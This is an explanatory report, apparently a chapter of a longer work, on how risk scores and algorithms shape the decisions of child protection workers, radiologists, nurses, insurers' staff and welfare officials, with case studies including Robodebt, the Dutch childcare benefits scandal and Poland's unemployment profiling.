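
A finding that workers reduced a racial disparity depends on what researchers compare the workers with. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the tool had made the screening decisions alone in Allegheny County, the gap between the shares of Black and white children screened in would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points when workers decided.

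Researchers watched and interviewed child protection workers to find out why they disagreed with the risk tool. Workers considered everything they knew about a report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. Together, these disagreements reduced the racial gap in decisions. Albright had earlier found the opposite in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

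But Allegheny never let the tool decide alone. The figures from Fogliato and colleagues include the county's actual starting point:

| Who decides | Reports involving Black children investigated | Other reports investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

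On these figures, the workers prevented the tool from widening the gap, but the tool did not narrow the existing gap. The simulated gap is smaller here than in the other study, probably because the researchers selected cases and set up the hypothetical policy differently. Cheng and colleagues also found that the gap was somewhat smaller than before the tool was introduced. They cite an evaluation commissioned by the county, which found that disparities in screening had fallen but disparities in accuracy may have grown.

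A smaller gap in investigation rates between groups isn't necessarily fairer, because a higher rate may protect children in a group that faces more danger. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than workers did, but that workers were trying to achieve something different. Workers' decisions to override the tool therefore can't be judged only by whether the agency later removed the child or received another call.

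### Does the influence of a score last?

The trial followed families for less than two years, and a tool's influence may fade as workers get used to it. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, morning screening teams could see the score but afternoon teams could not. They report that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families but did not increase investigations of high-risk ones. They also report that the effect weakened over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often.

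This evidence is weak. The researchers couldn't reliably tell morning from afternoon meetings before the tool was introduced, so they can't establish how the morning and afternoon teams differed beforehand. With the tool in place, morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, which on its face is evidence against a reduction. The draft also describes a before-and-after comparison that it later says was impossible, and it contradicts itself about the direction of some effects.

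Workers who are allowed to ignore a risk score may eventually stop paying attention to it. An agency that wants the score to have a lasting effect may then require workers to follow it, or presume that every high-scoring report needs an investigation unless the team gives reasons for closing it. The trial in Colorado gives little reason to expect large benefits from either change.

### Families' objections to surveillance

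An investigation can frighten or stigmatize a family even if the agency finds nothing wrong. About 37 percent of American children go through one before adulthood, according to research cited by Grimon and Mills. Critics such as Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, see prediction tools as part of a wider system for watching poor people. The first Allegheny tool used records that parents leave when they ask the government for help, but not when they pay for private help. The county's second version dropped public assistance data but added birth records.

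Part of this objection doesn't fit the evidence. Investigations did not become more common overall in either Allegheny or the trial county after workers got the tool. In Allegheny, the share of investigations that ended without new services or a link to an existing case also fell, from about 75 percent before the tool to about 67 percent afterwards, based on figures from Fogliato and colleagues. If an agency is going to investigate a fixed number of families, choosing those who need help is better for both children and parents.

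But roughly two-thirds of the investigated families still went through the process without either result. The hospital records in the Colorado trial couldn't show parents' fear, or whether a family avoided a doctor or a benefits office to keep another entry out of its file. Grimon and Mills found no significant drop in hospital visits overall, which is some reassurance about doctors but not about other services. When the agency closes a report, the family often never learns that it was made, so they can't challenge the records behind a score.

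Cheng and colleagues cite some critics who object to the debate about accuracy and fairness itself, because it leaves the structure of the child protection system untouched. A successful trial can't refute that argument, since it only compares two ways of choosing whom to investigate. Other critics, including the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, worry that counties will eventually let such tools make the decisions in order to save money. The Colorado results give counties no good reason to do that, because the teams that reduced injuries could ignore the score and didn't investigate high-scoring families any more often.

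## How do prediction tools change the judgment of doctors and nurses?

Doctors can usually ignore a prediction, as the Colorado screening teams could. A radiologist who disagrees with the software writes her own finding and signs the report. But hospitals choose which alerts appear on a clinician's screen and which steps must follow, and insurers decide what care they will pay for. A tool can therefore change treatment without changing any clinician's mind. Researchers have most closely studied how tools change clinicians' minds in radiology, where they can show many doctors the same image with and without a prediction.

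### An X-ray, a prediction and a patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2023, in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford. The experiment separately varied whether a radiologist also saw an AI prediction and whether she saw the patient's history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, had only the X-ray, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI lacked.

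Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to judge each case and treated their averaged opinion as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with a radiologist's reading in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them. In practice, showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the patient's history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

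When the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent. The prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologist would have been confident of the condition's absence without it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. They describe how a radiologist reaches an estimate as

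log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the odds of disease after the radiologist's own reading. "AI evidence" is how many times more likely the AI is to give this prediction for a patient with the condition than for one without it. A radiologist who used both sources perfectly would count only what the AI added to her own reading, and both *b* (the weight on the AI evidence) and *d* (the weight on her own odds) would equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. The researchers call this "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

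The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its prediction came from the same X-ray they had just read. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the chance at 40 percent, which is odds of 0.67. The AI puts it at 30 percent. Taken by itself, a prediction of 30 percent points toward disease, because it is well above the usual 10 percent, and the AI evidence comes to 3.86. With the estimated weights,

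final odds = 3.86^0.26 × 0.67^0.88 ≈ 1

so she raises her estimate from 40 percent to about 50. But she had already counted the shadow that produced the AI's 30 percent, and the AI's figure was lower than hers. The right adjustment may have been downward.

Uncertain predictions are harmful because of double counting. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make radiologists less accurate, because they would still adjust their estimates in the right direction. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit another explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists are willing to raise an estimate but never to lower one, perhaps for fear of liability.

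The researchers conclude that unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. This conflicts with the assumption that a professional with a tool must be the safest arrangement. Radiologists would lose authority over the scans sent to the AI and judge the others unaided.

The conclusion may not apply widely. About 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer tool that also read the patient's history would leave radiologists with less private information to add. The participants also had only instructions and fifty examples to learn when to trust the AI. However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting in a separate experiment.

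### When the suggestion is wrong

Radiologists who give a tool too little weight on average can still make a particular error by following its suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made its first 10 suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

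In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of a blood vessel, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI findings and once without. Some of the findings were false alarms that marked a harmless variation in an artery.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | False-alarm brain scans rated clear: no AI | False-alarm brain scans rated clear: with AI |
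|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced mammogram readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The mammogram experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each gap reflects the help that a right suggestion gave. The brain-scan experiment isolates the harm better because it compared wrong suggestions with none. But each of its percentages rests on only 30 readings, so the lack of any effect on very experienced readers could be due to chance. A hospital would also be unlikely to buy a tool that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

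The form of the advice could partly explain why one group of radiologists gave an AI too little weight while another made obvious mistakes by following it. Agarwal's participants saw a probability and had to work out what it implied, whereas Dratsch's saw a category the AI had already chosen, after it had chosen correctly ten times in a row. A category is closer to a recommendation, and in Kentucky, adding a recommendation to an unchanged score altered what judges did. Neither radiology experiment tested this explanation.

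*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to follow the daily work of nearly 400 radiologists, covering more than 100,000 scans, while a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs that is usually a blood clot. The radiologists agreed with 84 percent of the tool's positive findings and 97 percent of its negative ones. They rejected 30 percent of the positive findings at first and 12 percent by the second year.

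The radiologists may have learned from experience that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped looking hard enough to disagree with it. Either would explain the decline in overrides, and so would better software. Follow-up scans provide a partial check, but only on the opposite kind of override, in which a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged. In 54 percent of the follow-up scans, done within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, although treatment may also have dissolved some clots before the second scan.

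Some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. A patient's diagnosis may therefore depend on which radiologist reads the scan, much as a Kentucky defendant's bail depended on which judge took the call.

### Better cancer detection in Sweden

A large trial of breast cancer screening had more favorable results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer correctly got a negative result.

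The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse, and it did.

These results are a good reason to use the tool, but they do not show whether or how it changed the radiologists' judgment. The trial compared two ways of running a screening program. In one of them, the AI sorted mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and it helped the readers detect cancers. The additional cancers may have been found because radiologists read more carefully, focused on the right women, or accepted findings they would not have made themselves.

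A prediction tool can make a doctor more accurate whether or not she still exercises judgment. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a tool is right in 95. If she copies the tool without thinking, she will also be right in 95. If she examines every case, catches two of the tool's five errors and wrongly overrules it twice, she will still be right in 95. Her patients do equally well on average either way. But if the tool later develops a fault, a doctor who examines each case has some chance of noticing, whereas one who copies the tool will pass on every new error.

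Testing whether doctors have lost skill requires comparing their unaided work before and after they began using a tool, as researchers have done for colonoscopy.

### Advice from a language model

A language model can give a doctor an argument as well as a number. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, because it can convey more confidence than the answer warrants. None of the studies the review identified had tested this directly.

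The effect of prediction tools on doctors' judgment is hard to measure. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in breast imaging, presented some cases with a wrong risk estimate and a written "AI interpretation". It counted a response as automation bias if the doctor's BI-RADS category or proposed treatment matched the wrong suggestion. This definition includes doctors who would have misread the scan in the same way without any advice. A better test would randomly give doctors correct advice, faulty advice or none on the same cases, so that researchers could subtract the mistakes doctors make anyway.

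The simulation scored the diagnosis and the treatment plan separately, which is useful because a doctor may reject a model's reading of the image but still adopt the biopsy or six-month wait it recommended.

### Alerts that require a response

Hospitals can attach compulsory steps to an alert, which leaves clinicians less discretion than a prediction displayed beside a scan does. Alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, are a typical example, because delay can be fatal. A hospital's software might recalculate each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results, and alert the nurse when the risk passes a cut-off. The protocol might then require the nurse to repeat the vital signs, take blood for tests and call a doctor within half an hour.

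A nurse may think a patient's heart is racing only because he has just walked back from the bathroom. To depart from the protocol, she has to open a menu, choose a reason and perhaps defend it to the doctor. She doesn't have to justify following the protocol, although it may take more of her time and mean another needle for the patient. She still has the authority to depart from it, but the design of the menu affects how often she does.

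A protocol can also widen a nurse's authority. If doctors have signed a standing order, an alert may allow the nurse to start tests that she would otherwise have to request. The doctor then loses some discretion, and the nurse can act sooner.

A hospital can easily count how often staff dismiss alerts, but the count is a poor measure of their judgment. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and prediction software flags 16 of them along with 98 patients who don't, producing 114 alerts. A nurse with perfect judgment would dismiss the 98 false alerts, or 86 percent of the total. A nurse who dismissed all 16 correct alerts and 82 of the false ones would have the same dismissal rate. The hospital can tell these nurses apart only by checking what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

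In this example, staff deal with about six false alarms for every septic patient the software finds. If managers lower the cut-off to catch the four patients it missed, nurses will have more false alarms to work through and more reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

### An insurer's prediction of a nursing-home stay

Clinicians treating a nursing home patient can judge that she needs another week, but they cannot make her insurer pay for it. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people. Several use naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to review nursing home stays that follow hospital care. Its tool, nH Predict, uses data on past patients to estimate how long a stay will last, how much function the patient will regain and what help she will need afterwards.

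According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients' progress and may approve more days of care but may not deny them. If a coordinator cannot determine that the care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, reviews the case. Coordinators use the prediction tool nH Predict to help set the date of the next review. The company maintains that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the tool when they deny coverage.

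The health news outlet STAT reported that NaviHealth set a target for case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the days an algorithm projected, and later narrowed it to less than 1 percent (Association of Health Care Journalists, *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism*, 2024). When employees argued that patients needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. The series' entry for a journalism prize, *Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), adds that employees risked being fired if they did not keep almost exactly to the predictions.

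For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. The target applied to patients overall, so a coordinator could still have granted one patient an extra week if others left early. But a coordinator who regularly found that patients needed longer than predicted would have missed the target. If the reports are right, the target discouraged coordinators from using the one power they had, which was to approve more care.

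The figure of 16.6 days comes from the case of a patient named Walter, whose records the STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction in asserting that she had recovered too far to qualify for coverage. At least in her case, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that physicians do not rely on the tool, though it doesn't prove that the physician would have decided otherwise without it. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and that the tool exists to help plan a patient's discharge.

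Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that an algorithm made them instead.

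A Senate investigation cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 9, 2026) found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company adopted naviHealth's reviewers and the tool together, the increase does not show how much the tool contributed.

No court had ruled on the central question by the fall of 2026. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for a class action and required both sides to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The trial may come later, because at a hearing on September 1 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others.

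The March order also requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and on how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators from November 2017 onward. These documents could be better evidence than either side's description of the tool. If coordinators' jobs depended on matching the predictions, they had a strong reason not to approve longer stays, even though they had the authority to do so.

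## What happened in welfare offices when the tool's answer became the default?

A tool's answer is the default when it takes effect unless somebody changes it. During the 2010s, several governments made software's answers the default in their welfare offices. The four programs in the table led to defeats in court, public inquiries or both.

| Program | What officials decided before | What the software supplied | Who could depart from it |
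|---|---|---|---|
| Job support in Poland | Which unemployed people to help | One of three categories | The counselor, with a written reason |
| Home care in Arkansas | How many hours of care a person needed | A category with fixed hours | Not the nurse who did the assessment |
| Benefit debts in Australia | Whether a mismatch in income records showed a debt | A debt based on average income | Mainly the recipient, with payslips |
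| Childcare benefit in the Netherlands | Which claims to check and what to reclaim | A ranking of claims by risk | The official, at least on paper |

### Poland's three categories

Polish job centers could not afford to help everyone who registered. In 2011, fewer than 13 percent of registered unemployed people received training, a subsidized job or similar support. The law named priority groups, but these covered around 90 percent of the unemployed, so staff still had to choose whom to help.

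In 2014, the Ministry of Labor introduced a tool that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles". It took eight answers, including age, sex and disability, from the person's record, and a counselor asked the other 16 questions in an interview. Each answer carried points, and the totals determined the profile. About two-thirds of people fell into the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of programs. About 30 percent fell into the third. They could not use the regular programs, and local offices rarely ran the special ones meant for them.

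The ministry had used pilot data to adjust the formula so that it would put 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others, though the actual shares came out differently. It later changed the targets to 70 percent for the second profile and 15 percent for each of the others without asking parliament. A person's category therefore depended partly on how the ministry wanted to divide its budget. The ministry largely kept this power in Poland, although in a system-level bureaucracy one would expect software designers to gain it.

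Counselors could reject the computed profile but rarely did. Early official figures, cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, show that counselors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. The rate later rose but stayed below 4 percent. Almost half of the counselors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how.

Clerks could accept the profile with no further effort but had to type a justification to change it. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counselor. By 2015, 69 percent of interviews lasted four minutes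 or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions.

The override rate understates how much judgment counselors used, because they also decided what to enter. A question about what made it difficult for the person to take up work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. For a homeless person, one counselor ticked "too much competition" if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

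Counselors also had to interpret conditional answers. Someone might agree to a three-hour commute for a good enough wage, and the counselor had to decide whether that counted as being ready to commute. Unemployed people could not see the list of answers or what the counselor had ticked, and they had no right to appeal the profile. The ministry had advised counselors to conceal the questionnaire so people could not manipulate the result.

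*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, a later study (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that staff were critical of the algorithm and reluctant to override it openly, but sometimes worked around it, much as Wisconsin's child welfare caseworkers did when they adjusted ratings on the CANS form. If a counselor steered the answers to produce a particular profile, the statistics would count that profile as one she had accepted, so they can't show how common this was. According to AlgorithmWatch, practice varied by office, and in many areas the computer's decision was effectively final.

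Poland's Supreme Audit Office reviewed the profiling system and found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. In a government evaluation, 80 percent of job centers wanted the system changed and 44 percent called it useless in their daily work. The Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data the tool could use. The government then abolished profiling by the end of 2019. Because the court ruled on this procedural point, it did not settle whether a counselor who had four minutes and saw a green warning had real power to decide.

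### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas did not let nurses override the tool it used to set hours of home care. The state's Medicaid program, part of the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays attendants to help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as washing and eating. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgment to set the weekly hours of care. After that, a nurse still visited and asked the questions, but an algorithm used the answers to place the person in one of about two dozen categories. Each category came with a fixed number of hours, which the nurse could not increase.

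Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. After her 2016 assessment, the algorithm allotted her 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse could see what help Dobbs needed but no longer had the authority to act on it, so an override rate would be meaningless in such a system.

The state argued that its nurses had been inconsistent and that people with similar needs should get similar hours. That is a reasonable aim, and some people did receive more care under the new method. But the software had errors that came to light only because recipients sued. It failed to account properly for diabetes, and its mishandling of cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. A nurse with the power to make exceptions might have corrected some of these cases, and a pattern of exceptions could have alerted the state to the errors.

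Recipients challenged the system in federal and state courts. In 2016, a federal judge found that the state's notices did not adequately explain why it was cutting people's hours. In the state courts, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs in 2017, and a county judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm in May 2018 because the state had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it. As in Poland, the state lost on procedure, and a properly announced rule could have given nurses just as little discretion.

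### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a simple calculation can produce false debts when nobody checks its assumptions. People on unemployment benefit had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depended on what they earned in each one. But the tax office had annual totals from employers. When a person's total was higher than the earnings they had reported, the welfare agency suspected an overpayment.

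Before Robodebt began in 2015, a compliance officer would examine such a mismatch and could ask the employer for payslips. Under the scheme, the agency instead asked the recipient to explain it, mainly through an online system from 2016. If the recipient did not reply or could not produce payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose that a woman earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half, when she was on benefit. She really earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then nothing for 13. The software would calculate

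26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight

and conclude that she had been working while she claimed. To see the size of the resulting debt, assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. Someone with an income of A$1,000 would then be entitled to

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50

She had correctly received A$500, so the software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owed nothing.

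Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. But many people claim unemployment benefit because their work has stopped or is irregular, so the method was least reliable for the group the agency applied it to. Officers had sometimes averaged incomes before 2015, but the new scheme made averaging routine and removed the officer who might have noticed that a job had ended before the claim began. It also made recipients responsible for disproving a debt, which could require payslips from an employer they had several years earlier. At its peak, the scheme generated about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of mismatches the agency had previously investigated in a year.

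In November 2019, the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based only on averaged income was unlawful. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people on that basis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme, which reported in 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose this.

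Robodebt's software did what officials had specified, so calling the scheme a computer error is misleading. Officials chose an unlawful method and kept using it, and automation let them apply it to far more people than compliance officers could have investigated. If officers had still had to confirm each debt from payslips, the flawed calculation would have done much less harm.

The US state of Michigan similarly automated accusations of fraud. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) describes the state's MiDAS system, which sent unemployment claimants an online questionnaire with pre-loaded answers, some of which automatically led to a finding of fraud. Failing to respond within ten days also led to a finding of fraud. Accusations rose fivefold, to roughly 48,000, and the state seized tax refunds and garnished wages. About a third of the agency's staff who had dealt directly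 with citizens lost their jobs when the state introduced the system. After criticism, the agency had to create new roles to oversee MiDAS.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials, unlike the Arkansas nurses, formally kept the power to decide individual cases. The Dutch tax administration paid parents a benefit that covered part of the cost of daycare. After a large fraud involving another benefit, politicians and senior managers pressed the department responsible to find more fraud. The department began giving each claim a risk score, using a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications.

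The department sent the 100 claims with the highest scores to officials for checking. Because the department chose claims by rank, officials would have 100 to check even in a month when every parent had applied honestly. Officials could not see which factors had produced a score, so they could not judge whether a claim was suspicious or merely ranked higher than others. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's factors was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality, and judged the use of this factor discriminatory.

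An official who received a claim would usually ask the parents for more proof. A parent who could not show a receipt for a small amount might have to repay the entire allowance. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as possible fraudsters, and some parents lost their jobs and homes. The scandal led to a parliamentary inquiry and, in January 2021, to the resignation of the Dutch government.

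The size of these demands came from the law and how the authorities read it. If a family received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid €200 of its daycare bill, it owed the full €10,000 under the all-or-nothing interpretation. A proportional rule would have made the debt much closer to €200. Families who made small mistakes would still have faced ruinous debts if the department had selected them by lottery instead of by score. With a proportional rule, the model would still have singled out some families unfairly, but most would have owed far less.

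The software also changed how officials viewed the people it selected. Giest and Klievink, who analyzed testimony from the parliamentary inquiry, describe a formal separation between a team that looked for fraud and another that decided on benefits. In practice, the second team began to treat a high score as grounds for suspicion and expected parents to prove their innocence. According to one witness, officials then searched "very deeply". Managers assumed that the two teams were still separate and did not notice the change. Poland's override rate has no clear Dutch counterpart, because the model set each file's place in a queue, and an official could not undo that once the file was on her desk.

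Officials also believed they had little room for leniency. A former director-general of the agency testified that its systems and structures were a "straitjacket" that prevented a real assessment of the case. This testimony calls for some caution, since senior officials had reason to describe themselves as constrained. But the belief had a legal basis for years, because the country's highest administrative court had upheld the strict interpretation of the statute. In October 2019, the court changed its position and held that the statute's wording had always allowed the agency to consider proportionality when it reclaimed money.

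Few officials tested the limits earlier because of how they were managed. Fraud was a performance indicator, workloads were heavy, and staff who thought a parent had made an innocent mistake had no effective way to report it. The procedures and work instructions had not been properly adjusted to the risk model either. The model therefore did much to determine who came under suspicion, but the strict law and the pressure to find fraud explain better than the model does why a missing receipt could ruin a family.

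### Choosing whom to review in the UK

Choosing which claims to check is a discretionary decision, even if an official later examines each one fairly. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model to help make this choice for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department says staff will make all the decisions, while researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

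The model would select claims for a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether a claimant is receiving the correct amount. A review can uncover an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records an MP's question about how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. In October 2026, the government replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of these figures. That reply can be true even if a model selects claims for review, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation and a claim passes from one to the other only through a person.

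Officials may judge every file well but have no say in whose files they see, as with the Dutch tax returns that an algorithm picked for checking. They also learn nothing about the claims they don't review, much as court records can't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If the model overlooks a type of mistake, reviewers will not find it, and a later model trained on their findings will overlook it too. Also reviewing a random sample of claims would show whether the model finds more mistakes than random selection would and whether it picks some groups too often.

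Being selected for review can harm claimants even if their claims are eventually left alone. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman with a history of suicidal thoughts whose first recent review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025. It ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, although a complaints body found that the DWP had given her wrong advice. The department opened another review less than three months later, despite its own rule that at least six months should pass between reviews, and a third in November 2026. It then promised to stop. Her reviews began two years before the reports of the AI test, so they show how a review can affect a claimant but aren't evidence of a fault in the model.

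An earlier DWP model flagged risky requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit, for staff to review. The DWP told a parliamentary committee that agents had reviewed and rejected about 7,000 of these requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. Without knowing how many flagged requests the agents approved, we can't tell whether they exercised independent judgment. In early 2025, the Committee of Public Accounts criticized the department's use of machine learning to look for fraud, but the department insisted that there was nothing to worry about, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

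Removing a check can do harm even when the tool is simple, as a recent British case shows. The tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for families whose travel data suggested they had emigrated. Its staff had dropped a check against payroll records, which could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. About 23,000 families wrongly lost the benefit, according to National Audit Office findings reported in Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026). Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the auditors thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions but blamed the errors partly on staffing problems.

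### Caseworkers in employment services

Research on present-day employment services, much of it Nordic, suggests that caseworkers there lose more discretion than other officials. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (2026), Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 case studies, six of them from Sweden. They found that automation reduced discretion most in highly standardized fields such as employment services, while social welfare agencies and courts kept more human involvement. This fits the Polish case, where the ministry turned an interview into a list of fixed answers. But the comparison rests on only four studies of employment services and one of courts, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

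The studies also describe work that an override rate doesn't measure. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with 35 Danish caseworkers and interviewed five job-placement specialists. They highlighted how caseworkers document cases together. As with notes of a home visit, the important judgment may come when a colleague writes up the client's situation, before anyone sees a recommendation. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, reports that new systems often change caseworkers' tasks and responsibilities, and that staff must regularly adjust how they work.

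## Why do professionals follow a tool against their own judgment, or ignore it?

Polish job counselors changed fewer than 4 percent of the profiles their software computed. The median Kentucky judge overrode about two-thirds of the recommendations to release defendants without money bail. Both were allowed to overrule the tool, and trust in software can't explain the difference, since many of the counselors thought theirs was poor. Researchers have proposed several other causes, including fear of blame, lack of time, and the beliefs people hold before they see the tool's answer, but the evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

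### Blame for a visible mistake

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which of them changed decisions. In Kentucky, judges already had access to risk levels when the 2011 law added recommendations, and the method of calculating the levels stayed the same. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they could serve as a comparison group. Albright used these facts to study about 131,000 initial bail decisions, leaving out offenses for which police had to stop making arrests under the same law.

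After the law, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones, from a base of 31 percent. A judge who has heard "moderate risk" learns nothing more about the defendant from the advice to release him, so the rise suggests that recommendations matter for more than the information they carry.

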